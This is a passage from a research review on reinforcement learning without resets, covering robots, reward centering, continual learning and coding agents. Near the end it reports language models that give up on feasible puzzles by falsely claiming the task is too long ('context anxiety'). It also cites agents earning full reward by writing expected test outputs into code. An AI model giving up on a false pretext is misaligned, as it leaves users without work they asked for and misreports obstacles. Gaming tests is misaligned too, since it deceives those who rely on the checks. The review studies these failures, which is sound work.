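| PPO, Humanoid | 7.66 | 6.28 | 201.7 | 111.8 |
| PPO, Ant | 2.34 | 4.08 | 204.9 | 5.5 |
| DDPG, Ant | 7.13 | 4.60 | 21.0 | 29.3 |
| SAC, Walker2d | 5.84 | 5.75 | 76.4 | 197.8 |

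The higher cost reduced resets in 15 of 20 combinations. It sometimes raised the reward too, so a higher cost can help an algorithm find a better policy. But on the Ant, DDPG and TD3 lost more than a third of their reward and fell slightly more often. This fits Hisaki and Ono's finding that a cost of 10 worked better on the Ant than 100 or more. The 197.8 resets for SAC on Walker2d have a standard error of 133, so a few bad runs may account for the increase.

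Wan and colleagues did not measure wear. If every fall did the same damage to a physical robot, SAC's Humanoid would suffer about 99% less damage from falls under the higher penalty. It would still fall 2.2 times per 10,000 steps. At 0.015 seconds per step, that is about 53 falls an hour, which is far too many. The penalty also does nothing about wear from walking. An agent could avoid falls by landing harder or stiffening its joints, and neither would lower its reward unless the reward included the strain.

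### Letting the agent decide when to reset

An agent that controls its own resets could in theory avoid unnecessary ones. Wan and colleagues gave the agent one extra action, a number between 0 and 1 that sets the probability of a reset at that step. Random choices of this number average 0.5, so a robot exploring at random would rarely get more than a few steps from its starting position. They therefore drew much lower probabilities during the initial random phase of DDPG, TD3 and SAC.

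Many agents earned about as much reward as with automatic resets, and a few earned more, such as PPO on HalfCheetah and Ant. But DDPG, SAC and PPO agents reset more often than the simulator would have in 13 of 15 cases. On HalfCheetah, SAC's resets rose from 0.1 to 228.5 per 10,000 steps.

Results were worst on the Humanoid, which DDPG reset about once every three steps. It earned 4.10 per step, less than the roughly 4.6 a random policy earns with automatic resets. Automatic resets keep the robot out of positions from which it cannot recover. Without them, the agent has to visit those positions and learn to recognise them. As trained, these agents would be poor at deciding when a physical robot needs a technician. Some were still improving when training ended, so longer runs might reduce the number of resets.

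### Why long horizons are hard to learn

A designer can raise γ to make an agent give more weight to distant consequences. When Wan and colleagues raised it from 0.99 to 0.999, most agents performed worse. On the Humanoid with automatic resets, the four algorithms lost between 42% and 75% of their advantage over a random policy. On the Swimmer, however, TD3 and SAC improved several-fold.

Adding 100 to every reward did even more harm, although it should not change which policy is best in a continuing task. On the same Humanoid task, DDPG, TD3 and SAC ended up worse than a random policy.

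Both problems have the same source, which Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Centering*, explain by splitting the discounted value of a state s into three parts:

v(s) = r/(1−γ) + d(s) + e(s)

Here r is the policy's average reward, so the first part is the same in every state. It doesn't help the agent choose actions, because only differences between states matter for that choice. The differential value d(s) is the total by which future rewards from s exceed or fall short of r. The remainder e(s) approaches zero as γ approaches 1.

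In the paper's example, a process moves from A to B to C and back to A, with a reward of 3 for leaving A and 0 for the other moves. The average reward is 1 per step. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the values of A, B and C are 11.07, 8.97 and 9.96. At γ = 0.99, they are about 101, 99 and 100. The gap between the best and worst state stays at about 2, while the amount shared by all three values grows from about 10 to 100. A neural network has to learn this shared amount separately for each state. A 1% error in it would be about half the gap at γ = 0.99 and five times the gap at γ = 0.999.

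An offset makes the common part larger still. Adding 100 to every reward adds 100/(1−γ) to every value, or 10,000 at γ = 0.99.

### Subtracting the average reward

Reward centering subtracts the average reward r from every reward. This removes the common part of the values, r/(1−γ), which is the discounted sum of a constant reward r. At γ = 0.99, the three values in the example become roughly 1, −1 and 0. Adding a constant to every reward does not change the centered rewards, because the average shifts by the same amount.

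The agent doesn't know r and has to estimate it. The simplest method is a running average of the rewards, as in Farrahi and Mahmood's version of SAC. This estimate is reliable only if the rewards come from the policy the algorithm is evaluating. In one test by Naik and colleagues, a different policy collected the data, and the estimate settled near 0.5 instead of 0.25. An error of k in the estimate leaves an offset of k/(1−γ) in every value, which is 25 here at γ = 0.99.

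Their other method uses the temporal-difference error δ, the gap between the current estimate for a state and the bootstrapped target:

δ = R − r̄ + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

r̄ ← r̄ + ηαδ

R is the latest reward, r̄ is the estimated average reward, V(s) is the estimated value of state s, s′ is the next state, α is a step size, and η sets how quickly r̄ moves relative to the values. If r̄ is too low, the centred rewards are too high, so δ tends to be positive and raises r̄.

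With a separate table entry for each state, this removes most of the common part but not all of it. Each update changes one value by αδ and r̄ by η times as much. If everything starts at zero, r̄ therefore always equals η times the sum of the values. From this relation, the share of the mean value that the method removes is

ηn / (1 − γ + ηn)

where n is the number of states. In the three-state example with η = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the share is 0.3/0.31, or about 97%. The common part falls from 100 to about 3. At γ = 0.999, it falls from 1,000 to about 3 as well, so raising γ no longer makes the values much larger.

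Wan and colleagues added this method to all five algorithms. Over the 15 robot tasks, the average reward during training rose by 51% for DDPG, 22% for TD3, 158% for SAC and 9% for PPO. SAC's gain comes almost entirely from the Swimmer, and without it the mean gain is about 7%. DQN gained 11% on the Atari games. The team picked the best result for each version but tried more settings for the centred ones, which may account for some of the smaller gains.

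Centering removed almost all the harm from adding 100 to the rewards. It also made γ = 1 usable, whereas without centering the values could grow without limit. For the robots with automatic resets, raising γ from 0.99 to 1 in the centered algorithms changed the final reward by between −17% and +6%. An agent with γ = 1 does not discount a repair that is weeks away, but the reward must still include the repair, and the agent must see enough repairs to learn from them.

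A larger γ often still hurt performance in the tasks without resets that no algorithm had solved, although Naik and colleagues had found no such loss in smaller problems. The plain running average also worked surprisingly well with DDPG, TD3 and SAC, even though it lacks a theoretical guarantee for algorithms that learn from old data.

### Algorithms built for average reward

Other researchers drop discounting. Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025), in *EVAL*, point out that the effective horizon should be longer than the mixing time, which is how long a process's starting state keeps affecting its later states. Designers rarely know this time, and the computation discounted learning needs grows with 1/(1−γ).

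Their method multiplies the probability of each transition by an exponential of its reward, giving more weight to rewarding transitions. The largest eigenvalue of the resulting matrix gives the best average reward after a penalty for departing from a reference policy. The corresponding eigenvector gives the values, and a neural network approximates it when the matrix is too large to write down. The method compared well with other algorithms in stability and speed, but only on classic control problems, which are much simpler than a walking Humanoid.

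*Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) presents ACPO, an algorithm that maximises average reward while keeping average costs within set bounds. It reports better results in Gym tasks than other methods adapted for the same purpose. Such a bound could apply to falls or wear per hour. Like Hisaki and Ono's limit on resets, it may be easier for an owner to specify than a penalty for each fall.

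### Whether agents should keep learning after deployment

Even in a continuing task, a designer can freeze the policy after training, but in continual learning the policy keeps changing for as long as the agent is in use. *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Elelimy, Szepesvari and colleagues, 2025) argues that four standard practices, which reinforce one another, make continual learning hard to study. Researchers assume that an agent can revisit earlier states, they aim for a finished policy, they score it by expected total reward, and they test it on episodic benchmarks.

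They trained PPO on a Swimmer without resets for 50 million steps. All ten runs learned at first, and all had failed by about 20 million steps. Earlier copies of the same networks would have earned more reward from the states the failing agents were in, so the networks could represent better policies. The drifting angle that Wan and colleagues found in this robot may have contributed to the failures.

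The comparison with earlier copies is an example of deviation regret, a measure that Elelimy and colleagues propose. Deviation regret compares an agent's return from each situation it reaches with the return a modified policy would have earned from there. Average reward, by contrast, can depend on luck. If an agent's first, uninformed choice leads to endless games of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who always plays rock, it will outscore an agent that ends up playing Go against an expert, however well the second agent learns. Elelimy and colleagues concede that deviation regret cannot rank agents, because different agents reach different situations.

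Average reward and deviation regret can both miss lasting damage. If every policy eventually breaks a robot that nobody repairs, all of them have the same long-run average reward, whether the robot lasts an hour or a year. Deviation regret mainly measures how well the agent acts with the robot in its current condition. In one example from Elelimy and colleagues, staying in one state earns 2 per step, staying in another earns 1, and switching gives a reward of −10. At γ = 0.5, an agent that has moved to the worse state should stay there, because switching back is worthwhile only when γ exceeds 11/12. The agent incurs no further regret for having left, so if the worse state represents a robot with a bent leg, the reward lost to the damage soon stops counting.

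Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue that agents should keep learning whenever a trustworthy reward is available after deployment and the task is too complex to solve completely. A checkers program that has solved the game has nothing left to learn, but most environments change because of the agent's own actions, ageing hardware, new goals or unfamiliar situations.

Their main commercial examples are Lyft and Cursor. Lyft's system for matching drivers to riders learns from completed matches, and the company credits it with millions of extra rides and over $30 million in extra revenue a year. Cursor updates its code-completion model every 1.5 to 2 hours, and reported showing 21% fewer suggestions with a 28% higher acceptance rate. However, Cursor's training objective scores each suggestion separately, so a policy can keep learning indefinitely while its return leaves out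 any trouble that an accepted suggestion causes later.

Behdin and colleagues also simulated a pendulum whose joint gradually rusts. An agent that kept learning continued to swing it upright, while frozen copies of its policy failed because they had not learned to push hard enough. With an ordinary pendulum, the later frozen copies did as well as the learner. Because the rust built up at the same rate whatever the agent did, the agent could adapt to the wear but could not prevent it.

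One objection is that engineers can test a fixed policy thoroughly before release. Behdin and colleagues reply that fixed policies become unsafe as conditions change, or need people to intervene. Their reply supports updating policies, but not necessarily letting agents update themselves. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, calls for version control and regression testing when deployed robots learn, including checks that they retain old skills. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), agents store lessons from feedback while their neural network weights stay fixed, and other models can use those lessons.

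### The case for keeping episodes

Wang and Nguyen (2026), in *EA*, defend using episodes even for a task that never ends. Their agent manages a data centre with solar panels, deciding how many servers to run, how to cool them and how much capacity to reserve for urgent jobs. Frequent resets give it more varied experience and get it out of bad states, and a fixed episode length keeps episode totals comparable. Complete episodes also let the algorithm use observed rewards instead of estimating values.

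The agent could postpone jobs past the end of the episode, where their energy use no longer counts. Wang and Nguyen prevent this by leaving the remaining time out of the agent's input and making each episode longer than a day. The agent then can't tell an evening near the end from one in the middle, so it has to treat them alike. Postponing jobs in the middle leads to penalties for missed deadlines before the episode ends. Leaving out the remaining time, which caused trouble for Pardo and colleagues' agents, is an advantage here.

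With three-day episodes, the agent scored −84.6 (higher is better). Partial-episode bootstrapping scored −97.9 and an average-reward version of PPO scored −117.4. These results come from one application with six training runs per method, but they show that an objective that matches the task does not guarantee better learning. The agent's score fell to −112.0 with one-day episodes and to about −7,500 with half-day episodes.

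The method also depends on conditions that repeat. When Wang and Nguyen stretched half a day of data over three days and gave jobs a 72-hour deadline, every agent learned to run no deferrable jobs. Wear is more like this case than like the daily cycle of sunlight, because a gear stays worn from one day to the next.

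## Robots that learn with few or no resets

When a simulated arm knocks a cup off a table, the software puts the cup back with no extra work. In a laboratory, someone has to pick it up, build a device that returns it, or script a movement that restores the scene. Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) argued in *Leave no Trace* that waiting for such resets, more than slow data collection, is the bottleneck for many real-world tasks.

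Episodic training usually resets the environment every 100 to 1,000 steps, or every few seconds to every few minutes. In *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning*, Sharma, Xu and colleagues (2021) considered it more reasonable for a person to step in every few hours or days, which they equated with 100,000 to 1,000,000 steps. In between, the robot has to put things back itself. This saves human time, but the extra movement wears the robot's parts.

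### A policy that undoes the task

Eysenbach and colleagues trained two policies on the same robot. The forward policy attempts the task and earns the usual reward. The reset policy then takes over, and its reward is high in states that resemble the starting state, such as standing upright near the origin. The two policies take turns and can learn from each other's experience.

The reset policy can also block an action. Before the robot carries out action a in state s, the software looks up the action value Q_reset(s, a), which estimates how much reset reward the robot can still earn afterwards. The action goes ahead only if

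Q_reset(s, a) > Q_min

If Q_reset, the reset policy's expected return after a proposed action, is below a threshold, the forward attempt stops and the reset policy takes control. When a successful reset earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0, Q_reset is the probability of a successful reset, so a threshold of 0.4 blocks any action that leaves less than a 40% chance. In a small grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut manual resets by 78% without slowing learning.

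A single value estimate can be badly wrong about unfamiliar states. The software therefore trained 20 networks from different random starting points and, by default, stopped the attempt if any of them gave a value below the threshold. If the reset policy still failed after a set number of attempts, the software called for a manual reset.

This check lets a problem that would appear after the attempt affect the choice of action, even though the forward policy's return doesn't include it. The check forbids actions rather than penalizing them.

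Eysenbach and colleagues tested the method on five simulated tasks. Two of them, catching a ball in a cup and inserting a peg, are fully reversible. In another, an arm can push a puck out of its own reach, and in the last two, a running or walking robot can go over a cliff. The simulator left them there until the next manual reset.

With the puck, the method learned somewhat more slowly than training with a reset after every episode, but it reached the same reward with half as many manual resets. With the running robot, it needed about a tenth as many manual resets as ordinary training and reached a substantially higher reward, perhaps because the robot wasted less time at the bottom of the cliff. The puck task needed 64% fewer manual resets than ordinary training when the method was allowed one attempt at each reset, and about 86% fewer when it was allowed four, though the reward then fell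 by up to a quarter.

The ball task shows why a robot may need to undo a task after completing it. Once a robot with only a forward policy had caught the ball, it kept the ball in the cup because this earned the maximum reward. It never learned to catch a ball hanging below the cup.

With this method, a robot has to experience a disaster, or something like it, before it can avoid one. The method also treats all manual resets as equally bad, so a broken wine glass counts the same as a block out of reach. Eysenbach and colleagues suggested giving each kind of reset its own cost, but did not test this.

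### How episodic algorithms fared without resets

Sharma and colleagues formally defined the problem and created a benchmark for it, called EARL. The environment draws a starting state once and then keeps running. At every step t, the algorithm produces an action to take and a policy π_t, its current best guess at how to do the task. The action can differ from the one π_t would choose, because a robot learning to close a door has to spend some time opening it.

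EARL measures performance in two ways. Deployed evaluation tests each π_t from the normal starting states and adds up how far it falls short of the best possible policy π*:

D = Σ [J(π*) − J(π_t)]

Here J is the expected discounted return. The sum runs over all of training, so an algorithm scores better if it finds a good policy early. Continuing evaluation is the average reward the robot collects while it learns.

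An agent can collect reward during training and still fail when its final policy is tested. On the door task, SAC without any method for resetting averaged 0.373 reward per step during training, out of a maximum of 1, but its final policy scored zero in tests that began with the door open. Once a robot has shut the door, it can keep collecting reward by leaving it shut, so it has no incentive to open the door and practise closing it again.

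Before running the benchmark, Sharma and colleagues trained SAC on a simulated cheetah and a simulated fish, and increased the interval between resets from 1,000 steps to 200,000. Performance dropped sharply on both. The cheetah runs on an endless plane and has nothing to undo, so they attributed its drop to errors that build up when each value estimate relies on the next over a very long run. Setting the next state's value to zero every 1,000 steps largely fixed the problem for the cheetah. Pardo and colleagues had identified this zero as a mistake at time limits, but here it stopped the errors from building up. It did not help the fish, which has to leave its goal before it can practise reaching it again.

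EARL has six simulated tasks and resets them only every 100,000 to 400,000 steps. The table shows final test scores, out of 1, for the three tasks with a simple success reward. R3L alternates between a policy that attempts the task and one that seeks out unfamiliar states. VaPRL uses demonstrations to set increasingly difficult practice goals.

| Method | Moving a mug | Closing a door | Inserting a peg |
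|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, rare resets | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Forward and backward policies | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| R3L | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0.00 |
| VaPRL | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.02 |
| SAC, reset every 200 or 300 steps | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Without frequent resets, no method made progress on a set of kitchen tasks. R3L did best of these methods at picking up a light bulb with a robot hand, but it scored 729 against 2,029 for the agent that was reset frequently. According to the paper's text, R3L beat that agent at steering a four-legged robot around a pen, but the paper's table shows R3L scoring lower, at −186 against −42.

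Robots that learned without frequent resets were less affected by unusual starting positions. When the mug task began from random positions, the frequently reset policy lost 37.4% of its score, the forward and backward policies lost 14.3%, and VaPRL lost 2%.

### Turning back sooner and asking for help

Most of these methods switched between the task and the reset after a fixed number of steps. Patil, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *Intelligent Switching in Reset-Free RL*, proposed RISC, which switches once the robot is likely to reach its current goal anyway. It learns an estimate of

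F = γᵏ

where k is the number of steps the policy needs to reach the goal. At γ = 0.99, F is 0.82 at 20 steps from the goal and 0.13 at 200 steps. After t steps in one direction, the chance of switching is F × (1 − βᵗ), where β is a setting below 1 that discourages very early switches. The robot therefore spends less time on ground it already knows.

RISC matched or beat earlier reset-free methods on three of the four EARL tasks it was tested on. On the door and peg tasks, it also matched or beat an agent with frequent resets. Performance fell more when Patil and colleagues stopped bootstrapping at each change of direction than when they removed early switching, so early switching was not the main reason for these results. A change of direction doesn't end the task, and treating it as a termination makes the forward policy's values depend on when the other policy takes over.

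Zhang and Weihs (2023), in *When Learning Is Out of Reach, Reset*, let the agent request a reset when it appears to be stuck. Their software divides the recent record into blocks, measures how varied the states in each block are, and requests a reset when enough blocks show little variety. Nobody has to list the bad states in advance, which would be difficult because they depend on the agent's skill. For example, an agent early in training may be unable to retrieve an apple from behind a bowl that a trained agent could easily reach around.

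They tested this on a simulated robot that searches houses for named objects. After 100 million steps and 635 resets, it succeeded in 55.1% of searches in unfamiliar houses. An episodic agent succeeded in 50.4% with 2 million resets. Halfway through training, however, the episodic agent led by 43.1% to 21.6%. At ten steps a second, 100 million steps would take a physical robot nearly four months without a break, so reducing resets solves only part of the problem.

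### States from which the robot cannot return

If a robot has a fixed chance ε of getting permanently stuck at each step, the chance that it is still free after t steps is (1 − ε)ᵗ. When ε is 1 in 10,000, that chance is 90% after 1,000 steps, 37% after 10,000, and less than 0.01% after 100,000. An episodic agent is reset long before it reaches 100,000 steps.

In *REVERSAL-BENCH*, Shaik and Venkataraman (2026) tested this in simulation by making mistakes steadily harder to undo. In one task, an arm moved an object to targets set progressively closer to the edge of a table. The share of runs that ended with the object out of reach rose from 10% to 95% without resets, but stayed at zero with regular resets. The comparison does not count the resets against the agents that received them.

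Shaik and Venkataraman kept a fallen object within the robot arm's reach by placing a shelf just below the table's edge. The object left the table as often as before, but no run ended with it out of reach. A separate navigation task had a trap that pulled harder than the robot could push. Under Leave No Trace, R3L and RISC, the robot got caught more often as the trap grew, but never when the pull was weak enough to escape.

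Engineers have long changed robots' surroundings to reduce the need for resets. Zhang and Weihs point out that many reset-free experiments put barriers around the table so that nothing can fall off. The Open Ant's circle similarly turns the robot back towards the centre. Engineers can also pair tasks that undo each other, such as putting an object in a tray and taking it out. But a robot that has only worked behind a barrier has had no practice with open edges, which it may encounter wherever it works next.

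A safety check that predicts failures is less useful when the robot cannot prevent them. Shaik and Venkataraman trained a check much like the one in Leave No Trace, using labels from a program that tested whether each simulated state was recoverable. In the navigation task with a small trap, the check reduced the share of trapped runs from 63% to zero and doubled the success rate to 50%. With a larger trap, the share fell from 85% to 21%, but no run reached the goal. In another test, a cube was already sliding towards the table's edge. The check predicted falls very accurately, but the arm could not get in front of the cube, so the share of lost cubes barely changed, from 71.5% to 70.7%.

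### Large pretrained models and real robots in 2026

Many recent robots use vision-language-action models, large neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. In *CRONOS*, Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained two such models further with PPO on 16 simulated pick-and-place tasks, allowing 80 steps per attempt. The success rate depended heavily on the number of steps between scene resets.

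| Model | Reset every 80 steps | Every 320 steps | Every 2,560 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 65% | 37% | 0% |
| SpatialVLA | 65% | 25% | 2% |

The arm's starting pose caused part of the problem. Demonstrations usually begin from one fixed pose, and these models had learned to depend on it. Returning only the arm to that pose before each attempt raised SpatialVLA's success rate by 25 percentage points at the 320-step interval and by 10 at the 2,560-step interval.

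Resetting the scene whenever an object had fallen or moved out of reach gave the largest gain, raising SpatialVLA from 14% to 64% at the longest interval. It was still the best approach when every method was given 1,000 resets. Training the model to put objects back did no better than periodic resets. Wu and colleagues explain that putting objects back is as hard to learn as the original task, and that the robot can lose an object while practising it.

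In *Find Something You Can't Do* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a physical robot avoids the need for tidying by picking, after each attempt, a new task that the current scene allows. A vision-language model looks at the table and rules out impossible tasks from a fixed list, and the software favours the remaining tasks with low recent success rates. The vision-language model then judges each attempt from photographs taken before and after. The main robot policy stays frozen, while a smaller network learns to correct the robot's movements.

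Across eight tasks, the success rate, as judged by people, rose from 55% to 71.9%. In one six-hour run of 456 attempts, a person had to restore the scene 30 times, or about once every 15 attempts and every 12 minutes. That is far fewer visits than resetting the scene by hand after every attempt would have taken, but nobody could have left the robot alone overnight with the scene still needing to be restored that often.

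A robot can need far fewer human resets when its tasks are chosen carefully. *Practice Is Not Free* (Telrandhe and Sharma, 2026) cites a 2021 experiment in which a robot hand trained for over 60 hours without human resets because its tasks reset one another. The paper's own experiment used a low-cost arm with two such tasks, moving a cube from a table to a tray and bringing it back. People still stepped in 11 times in 51 minutes of robot time, including to set up the cube at the start of sessions.

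Telrandhe and Sharma recorded the time, joint movement and human help that each attempt required. They compared a rule that called a person only when the cube was out of reach with one that also did so after two failures in a row. The stricter rule required 10.4 seconds of human time per success, against 2.3 seconds for the other, but most of the difference came from cubes knocked out of reach. Stopping after failures offered little benefit, because the robot succeeded in 8 of 13 attempts that followed a failure, about the same rate as its 28 of 47 overall. With only five sessions, the comparison could easily have missed a moderate effect.

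These are laboratory setups, and large robotics companies may need less help. But neither arm worked unattended for long, even though Fang and colleagues started from π0.5, a strong pretrained model.

### Whether learned resets save wear

In 32 of the 79 valid attempts in Telrandhe and Sharma's sessions, the arm was bringing the cube back. If only the outward trip had mattered, a person could have returned the cube instead, and a requested reset took about 9 seconds. The arm also needed about 5 seconds after every attempt to return to its starting pose. Before Telrandhe and Sharma added this step, the outward task had failed all five times. Under the more lenient rule, the joints moved a total of 7,690 degrees per success, or about 21 full turns.

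A robot can move more without suffering more damage if each movement puts less stress on its parts. Under the fatigue law for tools, with b = 5, twice as many load cycles cause the same total damage if each puts 13% less stress on the part. A reset policy that prevents hard falls could therefore reduce damage to a robot's joints even if it makes the robot move much more. Eysenbach and colleagues' running robot went over the cliff far less often, but simulated joints do not wear, so the experiment cannot show whether preventing falls makes up for the extra movement. Telrandhe and Sharma had no condition in which a person reset the cube every time.

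They do propose a way to include wear in the decision. A scheduler would choose each attempt to maximise the expected sum of

G − λ_t t − λ_d d − λ_h h

Here G is the improvement in skill from the attempt, or 1 for a success if the policies are frozen. The other terms are time t, joint movement d and the number of human interventions h, each multiplied by a weight λ that the owner sets. The scheduler could attempt a task, move the cube to an easier position or ask for help.

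They have not yet run this scheduler on the arm. When they replayed a simplified version on their records, it never requested help at any value they tried for human time, from 0.05 to 4 times the value of robot time. The replay compared robot time with human time but included no penalty for joint movement, so wear could not affect the scheduler's choices.

Joint movement also may not be a reliable measure of wear, and Telrandhe and Sharma have not yet compared it with motor current or temperature. The Atari robot's joystick wore out under jerky movements but not under smooth ones, even though the total degrees travelled could have been nearly the same for both.

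## Software agents trained in disposable environments

A person may have to visit a robot's workspace several times an hour to reset it, but resetting a software project only requires a fresh copy of its files. Developers therefore commonly do a full reset before every attempt when they train coding agents, which are language models that can run commands and edit files.

### One task, one container

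A training task usually starts from a repository, which holds a software project's files and their change history. *Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards* (2025) describes software that builds each task its own container, an isolated environment with a specific version of the repository and the programs it needs. The agent reads a bug report, edits the code and submits its changes, and a set of tests then determines the reward. In *VerlTool* (2025), the reward is 1 if the agent finishes normally and every test passes, and 0 otherwise. Each attempt can last at most 20 minutes. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) recommends test results as the main reward for fixing bugs whenever tests are available.

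Training a software agent takes many attempts. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026) runs eight attempts at each of 16 tasks for every model update, using 128 isolated environments at once. *LEGO-RL* (2026) hides the repository's history during an attempt, presumably because the history might contain the developers' fix.

The episode ends when the tests run, and the next attempt starts in a new environment. The reward can therefore leave out several costs:

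- Code that passes the tests may be hard to change later.
- The agent may leave behind temporary files or running programs, which the reset removes.
- Reviewers may have to clean up the agent's work. Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *SlopCodeBench*, cite earlier research in which reviewers routinely removed redundant code that agents had written.
- The program may work only on the tested inputs. Auriel W, in *How to Stop Shipping Low-Quality RL Environments (with Examples)*, warns that an agent can earn full reward by writing the expected outputs directly into the code.

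When a deployed agent maintains a real project, leftover state is normal, since the repository persists and the agent's next task starts from whatever it left there. Auriel W counts leftover state between episodes as a fault in training software, because the agent is then rewarded or punished for things it did not do in the current episode.

*Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) moves training a little closer to deployment. When the conversation grows too long, the software replaces the messages the model can see, but the repository persists. Each episode still covers a single bug report, and success depends only on whether the final code passes hidden tests. None of these training methods rewards the agent for success on later tasks in the same repository.

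### Chains of changes to one repository

Standard coding benchmarks also reset between tasks. SWE-bench, the best-known one, starts every task from code written by the project's developers. Several evaluations published in 2026 instead let an agent's changes accumulate.

For *ChainSWE*, Jin, Tung and colleagues (2026) collected 100 chains of related bugs, nearly all of them three bugs long, from 54 Python projects. They tested seven models, first with the developers' fixes for all earlier bugs in place, and then with only the agent's own fixes. With the developers' fixes in place, GPT-5.5 solved 61% of first bugs, 70% of second bugs and 76% of third bugs, so the later bugs were no harder. With only its own fixes in place, it solved 63%, 41% and 28%. Letting agents keep their conversation from earlier bugs made almost no difference on average.

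*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses 98 larger tasks from seven repositories. Each task's score combines the share of required new tests that pass with the share of changed test results that are improvements. Across 12 models, agents added features at a fairly steady rate but kept breaking existing ones. On the scikit-learn repository, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 93.2% on separate tasks and 21.1% when its changes accumulated from task to task.

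In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran 100 sequences of three changes with five coding systems and two models. The agents attempted each second and third task twice, once starting from the developers' code and once from their own.

| Evaluation | Measure | Starting from developers' code | Starting from the agent's own code |
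|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | Bugs fixed | 58.9% | 36.5% |
| Deng and colleagues | Combined score | Over 80% | At most 38% |
| Pan and colleagues | New task solved | 45.6% | 40.0% |
| Pan and colleagues | New task solved, earlier tests still pass | 33.6% | 19.6% |

The rows are not directly comparable, because Jin and colleagues chose bugs whose fixes overlap, whereas 55 of the 200 later tasks in Pan and colleagues' sequences do not depend on the earlier ones. Chains of three are also short compared with the history of a real project. *SWE-CI* (2026) uses histories that average 71 consecutive changes over 233 days.

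### Failed fixes and code that passes

An agent may do worse on its own code because an earlier fix failed, or because the fix worked but left the code harder to extend. Pan and colleagues separated these cases by checking before each new task whether the agent's code still passed all earlier tests.

In about two-thirds of cases, the agent's own code failed earlier tests. Agents almost never repaired these failures, and only 1.9% of these tasks ended with every test passing, compared with 23.7% when the same tasks started from the developers' code. Agents also solved the new task itself 7.6 percentage points less often when starting from their own code. When their code did pass the earlier tests, agents succeeded on 56.6% of tasks from their own code and 54.3% from the developers' code, a difference small enough to be chance.

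ChainSWE's results fit this pattern. Agents completed 17.0% of whole chains when they carried their own code forward from one bug to the next, compared with 20.0% when each bug started from the developers' code. If successful fixes had often made the next bug much harder, the gap would have been far larger.

Ordinary episodic training already gives a failed fix a reward of 0. The reward omits only the further trouble that the failure causes for later tasks, because the episode has ended by then. Much of the drop in these evaluations therefore comes from mistakes that the agent's reward would have penalised, rather than from their effects on later tasks.

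Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, also found evidence that agent-written code can be harder to maintain even when it passes its tests. They removed the bodies of selected functions and had an agent rewrite them. They kept only versions that passed the existing tests but did not yet fix the bug in the benchmark's original task. An agent then tried to fix that bug in both the agent-written version and the human one.

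Across 16 combinations of four models and four benchmarks, the success rate was lower on the agent's version in 12, by up to 13.1 percentage points, equal in one and higher in three. The largest increase, 6.2 points, was one more successful task out of 16. In the 454 cases where only one version led to success, it was the human version 64.3% of the time. Differences in how the code checked its inputs and handled errors were the clearest predictors of failure on the agent's version.

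The two studies can both be right. Patel and colleagues' agents had rewritten the functions involved in the next task, while many changes in Pan and colleagues' sequences affected other code. The models also differed, and both studies ran each condition only once per task. Code that passes every test may still hinder the next agent modestly, but failed fixes appear to hinder it much more.

### Measuring messy code

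Orlanski and colleagues had 15 models build programs from scratch and then extend them in stages, across 36 problems with 196 stages in total. The best model, GPT-5.5, passed all the tests at 14.8% of stages, and no model passed every stage of any problem.

They also measured how much of a program's complexity sits in its most complicated functions. Each function gets a mass:

mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

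Here complexity is the number of independent paths through the function. Structural erosion is the share of total mass in functions with a complexity above 10. For example, a 100-line function with complexity 20 has a mass of 200. Ten 25-line functions with complexity 4 have a mass of 20 each, or 200 in total. A program of these 11 functions has an erosion of 0.5.

Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs and in 53% of the histories of 473 human-maintained repositories. Average erosion was 0.68 in the agents' programs and 0.34 in the human ones. This comparison is loose because the agents built new programs in a few large steps, while many of the human projects were already mature. The agents also did not attempt the later stages from clean code, so the experiment cannot show how much the messy code reduced their success.

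Instructions to avoid messy code cut GPT-5.5's average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of stages it passed fell from 14.8% to 9.2%. Across the models tested, such instructions made the initial code cleaner but generally did not slow its decline.

A designer could instead subtract a penalty for erosion from the reward, much as Wu and colleagues rewarded a robot for sparing its tools. This would help only if erosion predicts later problems. Patel and colleagues found that conventional complexity measures mostly did not explain which version of the code led to failure. Pan and colleagues tested six properties of agents' earlier changes and found that none predicted when code that passed its tests would hinder the next task.

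Orlanski, Patel, Pan and their colleagues also did not measure how long human reviewers or developers took to work on the agents' code. SlopCodeBench starts each stage in a new container and keeps only the working directory, so even in this chained test, programs the agent left running do not carry over to the next stage.

### Stopping with room to spare

Language models can process only a limited amount of text at once. This text is called the context and is measured in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Engineers at Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, coined "context anxiety" to describe how Claude Sonnet 4.5's behaviour changed near its token limit.

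In *Lost in Context*, Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) tested six models on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which moving n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The largest puzzles had 12 disks, and every solution fitted well within the models' limits. Other language models checked the answers for claims that the task was too long to complete.

Claude Sonnet 3.7 gave up with such a claim in 73.4% of its failures and DeepSeek R1 in 66.3%, compared with only 10.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 5.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Accuracy was 15.3 percentage points lower for answers that contained such claims, after adjusting for the model and the number of disks. The claims may not have caused all of that difference, since a model may also be more likely to make them when an attempt is already going badly.

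Igbinedion and colleagues further trained a smaller model on correct solutions without these claims, using only puzzles with even numbers of disks. On seven-disk puzzles, the measured rate of the claims fell from 0.63 to 0.34. On five-disk puzzles, accuracy rose from 76.7% to 83.3%, whereas training on all correct solutions, including those with the claims, lowered it to 46.7%.

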